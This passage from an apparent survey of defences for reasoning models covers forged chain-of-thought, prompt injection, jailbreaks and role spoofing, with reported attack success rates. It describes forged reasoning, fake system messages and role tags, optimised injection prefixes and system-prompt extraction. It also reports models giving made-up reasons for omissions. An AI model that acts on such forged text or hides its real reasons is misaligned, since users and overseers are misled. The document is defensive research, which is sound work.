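*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The cooking company's system message allows only answers about recipes. A request for a soup recipe in Spanish fits that restriction, so both instructions apply. The model should ignore a request for a weather forecast because it doesn't fit.

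Training GPT-5-Mini on these tasks raised the share of conflicts it handled correctly from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Science and maths scores hardly changed, but the share of chat comparisons the model won against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. A measure of how much users like the model's style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

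The ranking covers system, developer, user and tool messages, but not reasoning. Under the ranking, the umbrella notes are part of the user's message, so the recipe rule should override them. But the model can apply the ranking only after it has attributed the notes to a source. If it mistakes them for its own conclusion, it won't identify them as a user instruction to override.

The most relevant test used fake system messages, placed inside a lower-ranked message to give the attacker authority. The trained model resisted these much better than the original, so the training helps against at least one false claim about who is speaking. Forged reasoning often succeeded on the GPT-5 series, so running CoT Forgery on GPT-5-Mini before and after this training would be informative.

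### Recovering from bad reasoning

Because bad text will sometimes get into a model's reasoning, another approach is to train the model to recover from it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how well models recover without such training. They placed the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning in the reasoning slots of four larger models from the same DeepSeek series. The average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. They attribute the drop to ordinary training, which rewards correct final answers but gives models little practice at repairing a bad start.

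Their method, RECAP, provides that practice by placing up to 500 words of flawed reasoning in the reasoning slot for half of the safety-related training requests. The inserted text leans towards helping if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. For the cooking assistant, a weather question might come with the umbrella notes, and a soup question with notes concluding that soup is forbidden. The reward depends only on the final answer, and training applies only to what the model writes after the inserted text. The model therefore has to correct the flawed reasoning to earn the reward.

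The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same requests without the flawed starts.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT with harmful reasoning prefilled | 45% | 79% | 99% |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 24% | 73% | 89% |
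| Helpfulness on harmless requests, XSTest | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| Maths problems solved, MATH-500 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Ordinary training made the model safer but less helpful on harmless requests, while RECAP avoided that loss of helpfulness. RECAP's benefit depended on the inserted reasoning being flawed. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no insertion, probably because it could earn the reward by following the inserted text. Inserting flawed reasoning for every safety request also reduced the benefit, since the model no longer practised starting its reasoning well on its own.

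The researchers also replaced the model's entire chain of thought with harmful reasoning, and it still answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary training. It did almost as well when they inserted the same bad start three times, each time after an instruction to begin again. They call these attacks adaptive, but neither involved searching for new text that worked better, unlike Nasr and colleagues' attacks.

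Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that another model's bad reasoning poorly represents the mistakes a model makes itself, so their method collects the model's own mistakes during training. A guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning where it became unsafe and stores the fragment. The model later continues from that fragment and earns a reward if it reaches a safe answer. The store holds only the 256 newest fragments, so they reflect the model's recent mistakes.

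On Qwen3-8B, this training raised the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 56% to 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model answered slightly fewer harmless requests, 96.4% instead of 98.8%, and did no worse on the main maths tests. The other two models tested answered a larger share of harmless requests than before.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output against H-CoT prompts built from R1's reasoning. Of their tests, this is the closest to forged reasoning. The table shows how often each model resisted.

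| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3% | 1% |
| RECAP, as rebuilt by Zhang and colleagues | 2% | 10.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5% | 37% |

Self-ReSET did best by far against H-CoT, but the attack still succeeded 63–77% of the time against the two models trained with Self-ReSET. The same models resisted 82–98% of ordinary jailbreaks. Learning to recover from bad reasoning in the reasoning slot therefore gave only limited protection against imitation reasoning in the user's message. CoT Forgery might give different results because, unlike H-CoT, it includes a forged verdict.

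RECAP looks much weaker in this study than in its original paper. On the Llama model, Peng and colleagues' version resisted 99% of prefilled reasoning. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt RECAP because its code was not yet public, and they trained it on different requests. Their version resisted 41% when it had to continue from the model's own complete unsafe reasoning. Their test was also harder, because it combined this reasoning with jailbreak prompts, while Peng and colleagues combined the start of a weaker model's reasoning with plain requests. A high score against prefilled reasoning may therefore apply only to the kind of text tested. Both methods also reward a model for overriding its reasoning, which could make it less willing to rely on good reasoning.

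### Deciding before reasoning starts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that models in the DeepSeek-R1 series were safer with reasoning turned off, and tried to preserve that caution when reasoning is on.

Their method, PreSafe, starts with a safe model, which can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. The researchers record which requests it refuses and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then attach a temporary layer to the reasoning model. This layer reads the activations for the request, before any reasoning, and has to match the classifier's refusal probability. The training loss has two parts:

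*L* = *L*_task + λ *L*_align

*L*_task trains the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason through harmless ones. *L*_align measures how far the temporary layer's prediction is from the classifier's, and λ sets how much this error counts in training. Reducing the error also changes the model's own weights, so its activations carry a clearer safety decision before it starts to reason. The researchers remove the layer after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

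Across six models, PreSafe cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, from 44–69% to 0–4%. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. When one model was trained without the temporary layer, 54% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19% when it was trained with the layer. Refusals of ordinary requests rose on four models, by at most 7.4 percentage points, and fell on the other two. Reasoning scores stayed about the same on the two models that Chen and colleagues checked.

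An early decision could help when the danger comes from the reasoning itself, as with prefilled text or a long distracting puzzle. It is less clear that it would help against forged reasoning. The assistant reads the umbrella notes before it decides, because they are in the user's message. A forgery on a web page arrives after the assistant has already judged the user's request harmless. The main PreSafe experiments included neither forged nor prefilled reasoning.

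### Activation Consistency Training, step by step

A model that responded to the weather question in the same way with and without the umbrella notes would be safe from them, whoever it thought had written them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted an existing method to train reasoning models towards this goal. Their own training data contained injections and jailbreaks, but the umbrella notes can illustrate the steps:

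1. Make a pair of prompts. The clean one asks about Saturday's weather, and the wrapped one adds the umbrella notes.
2. Compare the two prompts from the end backwards to find the tokens they share. These are usually just the chat template's tokens: the marker that closes the user's message and the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In gpt-oss-20b there are six, and the last of them open the reasoning channel.
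3. Run the original model on the clean prompt and save its activations at the shared tokens in every layer.
4. Run the model being trained on the wrapped prompt and measure how far its activations at those tokens are from the saved ones.
5. Adjust the trained model to reduce the distance, then repeat with other pairs.

The loss is the total squared distance, averaged over the pairs:

*L*_ACT(θ) = E [ Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ *h*_θ(wrapped)[ℓ, *t*] − sg( *h*₀(clean)[ℓ, *t*] ) ‖² ]

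Here *h*_θ is an activation in the model being trained and *h*₀ is one in the original model. The sums run over the layers ℓ and the shared tokens *t*, and E is the average over pairs. The label sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the clean activation as a fixed target.

Suppose there were only one layer and one shared token, with two numbers per activation. If the clean prompt gave (1.0, 0.2) and the wrapped prompt gave (0.4, 1.0), the loss would be 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If training moved the wrapped activation to (0.9, 0.3), the loss would fall to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The model would then begin its reply in nearly the same state as it would without the notes.

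To limit damage to ordinary behaviour, the researchers add a second term that applies the same loss to harmless prompts paired with themselves. This keeps the trained model's activations on those prompts close to the original ones.

The loss covers only the few tokens just before the reasoning starts. The model can still attend to the umbrella notes as it reasons, so the method works only if the model's state at those tokens largely determines its response. But the method doesn't require anyone to write or check model answers. The main alternative, Bias-Augmented Consistency Training, trains the model to reproduce the complete reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the clean prompt.

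### Results against fixed and adaptive attackers

Shah and colleagues tested both kinds of consistency training on five models from four families. They trained separate versions against injections, using 500 attack pairs, and jailbreaks, using about 100. The injections tried to make the model begin its answer with the word "Hacked". The fixed attacks came from ready-made templates, while the adaptive attacks came from a new attacker trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model.

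The table gives attack success rates before and after Activation Consistency Training.

| Model | Injection, fixed | Injection, adaptive | Jailbreak, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% → 0.2% | 100% → 63% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 0.7% | 96% → 59% | 100% → 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91% → 34% | 91% → 50% | 97% → 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% → 39% | 100% → 37% | 94% → 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77% → 2% | 100% → 96–100% | 88% → 33% |

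Fixed tests would have made the defence look almost perfect on Gemma, where the adaptive attacker still succeeded nearly every time. But the rates in the fixed column are averages over single attempts, while an injection in the adaptive column counts as successful if any of eight attempts works. On gpt-oss-20b, the adaptive attacker did slightly worse with eight attempts than the ready-made templates did with one. That attacker was evidently weak, and a better one would probably succeed more than 37% of the time.

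The jailbreak results are much better, perhaps because the clean version of a jailbreak is a request that the model usually refuses. Training then only has to restore that refusal, whereas the right response to an injected prompt depends on the user's task. But the jailbreak attackers were also trained on fewer attempts, about 1,800 each compared with about 19,200 for the injection attackers.

Activation Consistency Training resisted adaptive injections better than the output-based method on every model except Phi-4-reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 59% of the time after activation training and 94% after output-based training. Activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2 to 8 percentage points. The injection-trained gpt-oss-20b also fell from 89% to 72% on simple classification tasks with no attack present. These tests don't measure whether the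 trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Shah and colleagues also prefilled the jailbreak-trained models' reasoning with a chain of thought in which the original model had decided to comply. Models trained with Activation Consistency Training refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs followed the prefilled reasoning. In a variant on Qwen3-8B where the prefilled reasoning was unfinished, the model continued it in the same direction for 342 tokens on average before changing course, and refused 95% of the time.

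To find out what the training had changed, the researchers calculated the average difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens. Adding this difference to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made it refuse every jailbreak and 21% of harmless requests. Subtracting it from the trained model's activations cut its refusal rate to 1%. The effect was similar on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other models.

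The jailbreak training seems to have made the Qwen models more likely to refuse, and nothing suggests that it taught them to tell who wrote which text. It might still stop forged reasoning in a chat message, because a request and the same request with a forgery added would make an ideal training pair, but nobody has published a test of this. The method is also untested on agents that read web pages during a task, where a forgery would appear after the tokens that the training covers.

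### Learning what attacks look like

Training on attack examples can teach a model to recognise features that attacks usually share instead of what makes them attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in two well-known defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ fine-tunes a model on inputs that separate the instruction from the data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to an injected one.

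In the training data for such defences, the attack often comes late in the input. The researchers therefore put two harmless questions in one prompt and measured how often models refused each. The table shows the refusal rates for MMLU questions, with the earlier question's rate before the slash.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% / 4% | 6% / 90% | 3.5% / 34% |
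| Mistral | 3% / 2% | 2% / 62% | 1% / 90% |

A model should ignore an extra task that comes from a web page, but answer both questions if the user asked them. The defended models had apparently learned to infer who was asking from a task's position. Inserting one word common in attacks, such as "override", also raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting a random technical term did not. On topics missing from the defence's training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%.

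Training against forged reasoning, which Li and colleagues didn't test, could go wrong in the same way. If every forgery in the training data came at the end of a message and used the same stock phrases, the model might still accept one that came earlier and used other words.

Such shortcuts can remain even when models are trained explicitly on who wrote what. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to answer whether a message came from a tool. They trained one copy on tool results with misleading content, such as text that reads like a user's request, and the other on tool results with typed imitations of role tags. They then tested both on attack formats that were not in the training data.

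| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% correct | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own tags | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other tags | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new examples of the attack it was trained on, but training on fake tags gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave little protection against fake tags. The researchers' toy model was also vulnerable to fake tags after training on misleading content. Forged reasoning is a kind of misleading content, and an attacker can easily add typed thinking tags to it, so a developer would have to train against both.

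The experiment included no copy of the model trained on both kinds of attack, so combined training might still work. Edelman and colleagues expect that future models may resist these particular attacks after such training, but they doubt that adding more special cases will reliably teach the correct rule. The models in their test also only had to name a message's source, and a model that names it correctly could still act on the message as if it came from someone else.

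## Whether a model can resist forged reasoning and still trust its own

A model that can't tell who wrote a passage might still resist forged reasoning by becoming suspicious of anything that reads like reasoning. Ye and colleagues think the leading closed models now do something like this, and they consider it a safety problem in its own right. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model that can't perceive the source of text can reject forged reasoning only by doubting all text that reads like reasoning.
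2. The model's own chain of thought reads like reasoning, so the model has to doubt that too.
3. A chain of thought that the model doubts has less influence on what the model does.
4. The chain of thought therefore explains the model's actions less well to anyone who reads it.

Ye and colleagues add that this kind of defence is brittle, because attackers can keep rewording a forgery until it stops looking suspicious, and that checking whether its own thoughts are legitimate takes up some of the model's capacity. They expect the same problems with other roles. A model that learns to suspect every request to upload a file will also suspect the user's genuine requests, and will then follow its own judgement instead of the user's authority.

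### Whether models are blind to the source

The argument applies only to models that can't perceive where text came from, and some evidence suggests that models sometimes can. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a short thought about leaving out an obvious choice. In a case study, when they put this thought in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's request, but when they put it in the real reasoning slot, the model treated the omission as its own decision.

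Han, Lee and Do (2026) found something similar in *RFEval* with closed models, whose reasoning slots outsiders can't edit. When they supplied the reasoning through ordinary messages instead, the models often took it for the user's input.

Neither team was trying to fool the models about authorship, and a short thought about Einstein contains far fewer markers of reasoning than a CoT Forgery passage. The results show that models can notice the source of a crude imitation, but leave open whether gpt-oss-20b could do so with good forgeries, which score higher on CoTness in that model than its own reasoning does.

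### Recognising text by how likely it was

Even a model that ignored role tags would have another possible clue to authorship, which is how likely it would have been to write the text itself. At each position a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a passage of *n* tokens has an average log-probability:

ℓ = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

A model's own writing should score near its usual level, and an outsider's should usually score lower. Suppose tokens average −0.7 in the model's own reasoning and −1.0 in an imitation, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the tokens vary independently, the uncertainty in the average over *n* tokens is 1/√*n*. That is 0.33 over nine tokens, which is enough to hide the difference of 0.3, but only 0.1 over 100 tokens, which makes the difference clear. A model that used this clue could doubt the forgery and still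 trust its own reasoning, in which case the second step of the argument would fail.

This has two problems. An attacker with a copy of an open model can have it write the forgery, as Illendula and colleagues did for their own-voice attacks, and the text will then look as likely as anything else the model writes. A model may also have this information without using it. The open models that Napa and colleagues tested were little better than chance at noticing changes to their reasoning. When told that one step had been paraphrased or removed, they picked the right place only a few per cent of the time. They were much better at finding an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem (42.5–89.5%), but that only requires recognising that the step is irrelevant.

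### How well models recognise inserted text

Napa and colleagues expected closed models to do better but couldn't test them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, tested several. Prefill awareness is their term for a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from inserted or edited text.

The researchers wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's thinking, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

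Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. It detected inserted thinking most often. The table breaks down those cases by whether the model detected the insertion and whether it returned to its original preference. The two figures marked "about" are derived from the study's published rates.

| Claude Opus 4.5, inserted thinking | Returned to its own preference | Went along with the insertion |
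|---|---|---|
| Identified the text as inserted | about 24% | 11% |
| Took the text for its own | 25% | about 40% |

These figures probably underestimate what the model can do, because it had to answer the question about authorship without reasoning first. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of inserted thinking. But in a separate test, when models were simply asked to continue an altered conversation, they almost never raised the question of authorship themselves, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

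Whether models recognised inserted thinking depended heavily on surface cues. Claude models were much more likely to detect it when another model had reworded it, and detection was less likely when it imitated the target's own responses. An attacker can control both the rewording and the imitation. In one set of agent transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident.

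Two results suggest that suspicion of forged text can spread to genuine text. Warning models about possible insertions raised detection, but it also made them deny writing more of the text that nobody had altered. When asked about transcripts of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 had no false alarms, which shows that this spread isn't inevitable, but it was also cautious about denying authorship and caught only a third of insertions.

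The thinking test is limited for closed models because the researchers couldn't write in the hidden reasoning slot and instead opened a block of typed thinking tags in the visible answer. They also didn't test whether models with more prefill awareness resist forged reasoning better, so the link charlescye sees between such awareness and resistance to prompt injection remains anecdotal.

### Doubting the source and doubting the content

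The cooking assistant could doubt the source of the umbrella notes and reject them because it concludes that it didn't write them. It could also doubt their content and reject them because it finds no rule about umbrellas in the company's system message. Checking the system message works just as well if the assistant invented the rule itself.

Across all the models and types of insertion that Wang and colleagues tested, detecting inserted text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). Style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected whether the model returned to that preference.

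This weakens the claim that a model must distrust all reasoning if it cannot tell where the reasoning came from. It could instead check particular conclusions, as people who reason well do with their own thoughts. A model that never revised its reasoning would carry every early mistake through to its answer. On this view, training on flawed reasoning, as in RECAP, teaches something useful even when no one is attacking the model.

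Experiments on mathematics support this. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* describes how nine open models recovered from errors, false facts and irrelevant text that researchers had put into their reasoning. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning made such expressions rarer and lowered accuracy, even though the content was still correct. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, but the doubts appeared in the text, so a reader could follow why a model had changed its approach.

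RECAP also seems to encourage this kind of open doubt. Peng and colleagues found that models trained with it more often revised unsafe or mistaken reasoning partway through. The models' mathematics scores held steady, which suggests that they still relied on their reasoning. This evidence is indirect, though, because RECAP training never inserted flawed reasoning into mathematics problems. A model could still trust its algebra but learn to distrust its reasoning about what is allowed, and safety monitoring depends most on that second kind of reasoning being accurate.

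Checking content has limits as a defence. A forged note saying that the company has extended its service to weather forecasts for the summer is plausible, and the assistant could reject it only by requiring every such claim to appear in the system message. If the model rechecked all its conclusions this strictly, it would gain little from having reached them earlier. Ye and colleagues are therefore right that a model must give up some trust in its own reasoning, but the loss may be small if it checks only claims about permission and writes those checks down.

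### What an explanation could lose

Reasoning and action are strongly linked in some models that have had no special training against forgeries. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, models included the obvious choice in over 99% of ordinary lists, but in only 7–44% after the researchers inserted a thought about leaving it out. Some of the inserted thoughts gave a hateful reason for the omission. When asked why the item was missing, the models gave that reason only 1–18% of the time, and otherwise usually made up a respectable one. A reader could have found the real cause in the chain of thought, but usually not in the model's later account.

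If hardening (training a model to resist attacks) weakened that link, the chain of thought would become more like the later account. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks has this effect, and calls such training "a bad-for-safety solution".

### A test before and after hardening

Researchers could settle this by editing a model's genuine reasoning, both before and after the model is hardened, and measuring how its answers change. Suppose the cooking assistant works out that soup for six people needs three litres of stock, and a researcher changes "three" to "five" in its reasoning. The assistant might tell the user five litres. It might correct the error by writing that half a litre each makes three, and answer three. Or it might answer three without correcting the "five" in its reasoning.

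Only the silent change is bad for someone trying to understand the model, so the harm that Ye and colleagues predict would appear as a rise in silent changes. A fall in the share of answers that follow the edit isn't enough to show that hardening has done harm, because the model may have become better at openly correcting mistakes.

In this test, a hardened model might ignore an edit because it recognises that someone else wrote it, which would mean the defence had worked, not that the model had stopped trusting its own reasoning. Researchers could avoid this problem by swapping in a chain of thought that the same model wrote for the same question when it reached a different answer. They would also need to compare the hardened model with a copy that had received the same amount of ordinary training, since ordinary training alone can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answer.

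Han and colleagues have built most of the necessary apparatus. Their benchmark contains 7,186 problems, each with a piece of flawed reasoning to insert. A model counts as faithful on a problem only if it meets three conditions:

faithful = consistent without the insertion × consistent with it × influenced by it

Each term is 1 or 0. An output is consistent if the reasoning and answer agree, or if the model explains why they differ. The model is influenced if the insertion changes its answer or the conclusion of its later reasoning. Twelve open models failed at least one condition in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they were inconsistent after the insertion.

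The combined score would be a misleading measure of hardening, and its separate terms would be more useful. A model that openly corrects the flaw and returns to its original answer is consistent, but it doesn't count as influenced, so it scores 0. Successfully training a model to correct flaws openly could therefore lower its score.

The benchmark does show why a comparison with ordinary training matters. Reinforcement learning, added after training on worked examples, lowered the faithfulness score from 60% to 46% in one model family (MiMo) and from 61% to 51% in another (Olmo). Han and colleagues think this happens because the reward depends on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning supports that answer. The gpt-oss models scored only 27–32%, often because they abandoned the inserted reasoning without identifying what was wrong with it. Yet forged reasoning in a user's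 message usually fooled those models, so a weak link between reasoning and answer evidently doesn't protect a model from forgeries.

### The nearest existing study

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a language model hardened against forged reasoning. The closest work, by researchers at Apple, is on models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model by reinforcement learning and tested it repeatedly during training. In one version of the training, 40% of the questions came with a caption or an opening piece of reasoning, which could be right or wrong.

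This made the model much more resistant to misleading captions but helped less against misleading reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models treat a caption as optional information but a line of reasoning as something they must continue. The model's answers also agreed less and less with its reasoning as training went on.

The agreement between reasoning and answers also declined in the versions trained without misleading text, and on questions with misleading captions the hardened version was the most consistent of the three. The decline therefore probably came from rewarding correct answers and was not the predicted side effect of hardening, though hardening failed to stop it. Results varied so much between repeated runs that the choice of training data sometimes mattered less than chance. The researchers measured whether reasoning and answer agree, which they distinguish from whether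 the reasoning caused the answer.

The comparison of finished models is similarly mixed. Among the open models, the most robust were the least consistent, as a trade-off would predict. But the closed models, from OpenAI and Google, were both more robust and more consistent, so a model can have more of both.

### Training the link back in

Some researchers train models to make their answers depend more on their reasoning. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, 2025) corrupts a step of the model's reasoning, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus, and penalises the model if it still gives the original answer. RECAP does nearly the opposite, rewarding the model for escaping from bad reasoning. A developer who wanted both behaviours would have to reward the model for departing from the reasoning when it explains the departure, and penalise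 it for departing without explanation.

Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it. This kept answers and reasoning consistent, but when combined with the misleading text, it taught the model to follow helpful captions and reasoning rather than to tell good ones from bad.

Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had more success at repairing the link after other training had damaged it. They increased the mutual information between the chain of thought *C* and the output *A*:

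*I*(*C*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the output, and *H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains once someone has read the reasoning. In three models with degraded reasoning, this recovered most or all of what a monitor had lost. They discuss damage from causes such as compressing the reasoning and training it against a monitor, but not from hardening against forgeries.

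Strengthening the link between a model's written reasoning and its answers could make forged reasoning more dangerous, because the model would act more reliably on any reasoning it mistook for its own. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a somewhat reassuring experiment, in which a model trained to depend more on its written reasoning followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, and its reasoning still showed the hints' influence. But those hints didn't imitate the model's reasoning, so a developer who used this training to repair a hardened model would need to test it against forged reasoning again.

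## Building the source of each token into the model

A model that received the source of every token directly could resist forged reasoning without relying less on its own. The special tokens in a chat template partly provide this information, and an outsider normally can't produce them. But they appear only at the edges of a message, and models often judge the source by the style of the text instead. Several research groups have therefore changed the model itself so that every token carries a signal of its source. The software that assembles the input sets this signal, so an attacker can't change it by choosing different words.

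Nobody seems to have published a test of these designs on forged reasoning. The evidence for them comes from tests on ordinary prompt injections, mostly with small models that don't reason before they answer.

### A source vector for every token

A model starts by looking up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The word "umbrella" has the same embedding in a system message as on a web page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a second, very small table with one learned vector for each of four sources: the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The model adds the two together:

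input = embedding of the token + vector of its source

The test closest to forged reasoning was an attack that placed a fake assistant answer in the outside data, followed by a new instruction. After ordinary training with no attack examples, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on a Llama-2-13B model that had only special tokens to separate the parts of the input, and 60% of the time with source vectors. Training on attack examples cut both rates to zero. A variant that the training had not covered succeeded 9% of the time with only special tokens and 0.5% of the time with source vectors.

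These early results come from a 2023 model and fixed attacks. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their method offered limited protection against adaptive ones.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding something to them. If *E*(*x*) is the usual embedding of token *x*, the model receives:

input(*x*) = *E*(*x*) if *x* is part of the instructions, and *R* *E*(*x*) if *x* is part of the data

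The rotation *R* splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

*R*(*a*, *b*) = (−*b*, *a*)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the embedding of "umbrella" were (0.8, 0.3). The word would keep that vector in an instruction, but in data its vector would become (−0.3, 0.8). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.

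The rotation also preserves the relations between words. If "rule" were (0.6, 0.5), its data version would be (−0.5, 0.6). Multiplying the vectors for "umbrella" and "rule" number by number and adding the results gives 0.63, whether both words are instructions or both are data. The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about language. The method also adds no parameters.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks. They compared ASIDE with models that had the same training, special tokens around instructions and data, and a prompt explaining which was which. The table gives average success rates for attacks that hid instructions in data.

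| Test | Special tokens and explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attack at the end of the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attack at the beginning and end | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the first StruQ test, it cut attack success from 33% to 10% on Mistral 7B but made almost no difference on Llama 2 7B. Against attacks typed by the user, it lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by three on another and not at all on the fourth.

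Wu and colleagues' source vectors did little better than special tokens in this comparison, possibly because their signal fades in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer with either source vectors or ASIDE. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with source vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while its accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher.

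Zverev and colleagues also checked that the model used the rotation. When they gave the words of an injected instruction unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the instruction almost twice as often. The debate over CoTness lacks this kind of direct intervention.

However, ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data. The software could rotate the umbrella notes if they were on a web page, but rotating them in a chat message would mean rotating the user's request too. Spotlighting has the same problem. The design would need another transformation for the model's own reasoning, and Zverev and colleagues leave such extensions to future work.

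### Repeating the signal at every layer

If the signal fades on its way through the model, one remedy is to keep adding it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer its own table of source vectors. At layer *j*, a token with activation *x*ⱼ and privilege level *k* becomes:

*x*ⱼ′ = *x*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ(*k*)

The vector *s*ⱼ(*k*) differs from layer to layer, so it can suit the form of the activations in each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model.

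Kariyappa and Suh trained models to prefer the right answer over the one an injection was meant to produce. Simple fixed attacks then almost never worked, however the model received the signal marking each token's source. The researchers therefore tried a much stronger attack, which used full access to the model's weights to optimise a 100-token prefix over 200 steps to make the model print "hacked!". The table shows how often this attack succeeded.

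| Model | Special tokens | Source vectors at the input | Source vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Repeating the signal helped on all three models, but adding it only at the input left the smallest model more vulnerable than using special tokens did. The loss in answer quality was usually small, although it was 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B under a different training method.

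The attack optimised strings of tokens rather than imitating a role, and the tests covered only single exchanges, not agents. System and user instructions shared the top privilege level, so this version gives the cooking company's rule no more weight than the user's notes. The model's own output has a separate level, which could help expose forged reasoning, but that level is the lowest of the three. A reasoning model would need to learn to act on its own output even though that output has no authority over the user.

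### Gaps in the position numbers

A model also receives a number for each token's position, and software controls those numbers too. Wang and colleagues found that models can treat whatever comes first as the system's text, and proposed leaving a gap in the numbering between messages. If the last system token is number 8, the first user token would normally be number 9. With a gap of 512, it becomes number 521, and the numbering continues from there.

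They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with such gaps, using data that contained no attacks. The table shows how often the models resisted two kinds of attack.

| Attack | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system message | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Taking over the model's task | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

On another set of attacks, the gap slightly lowered Llama's resistance, from 90% to 85%. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same.

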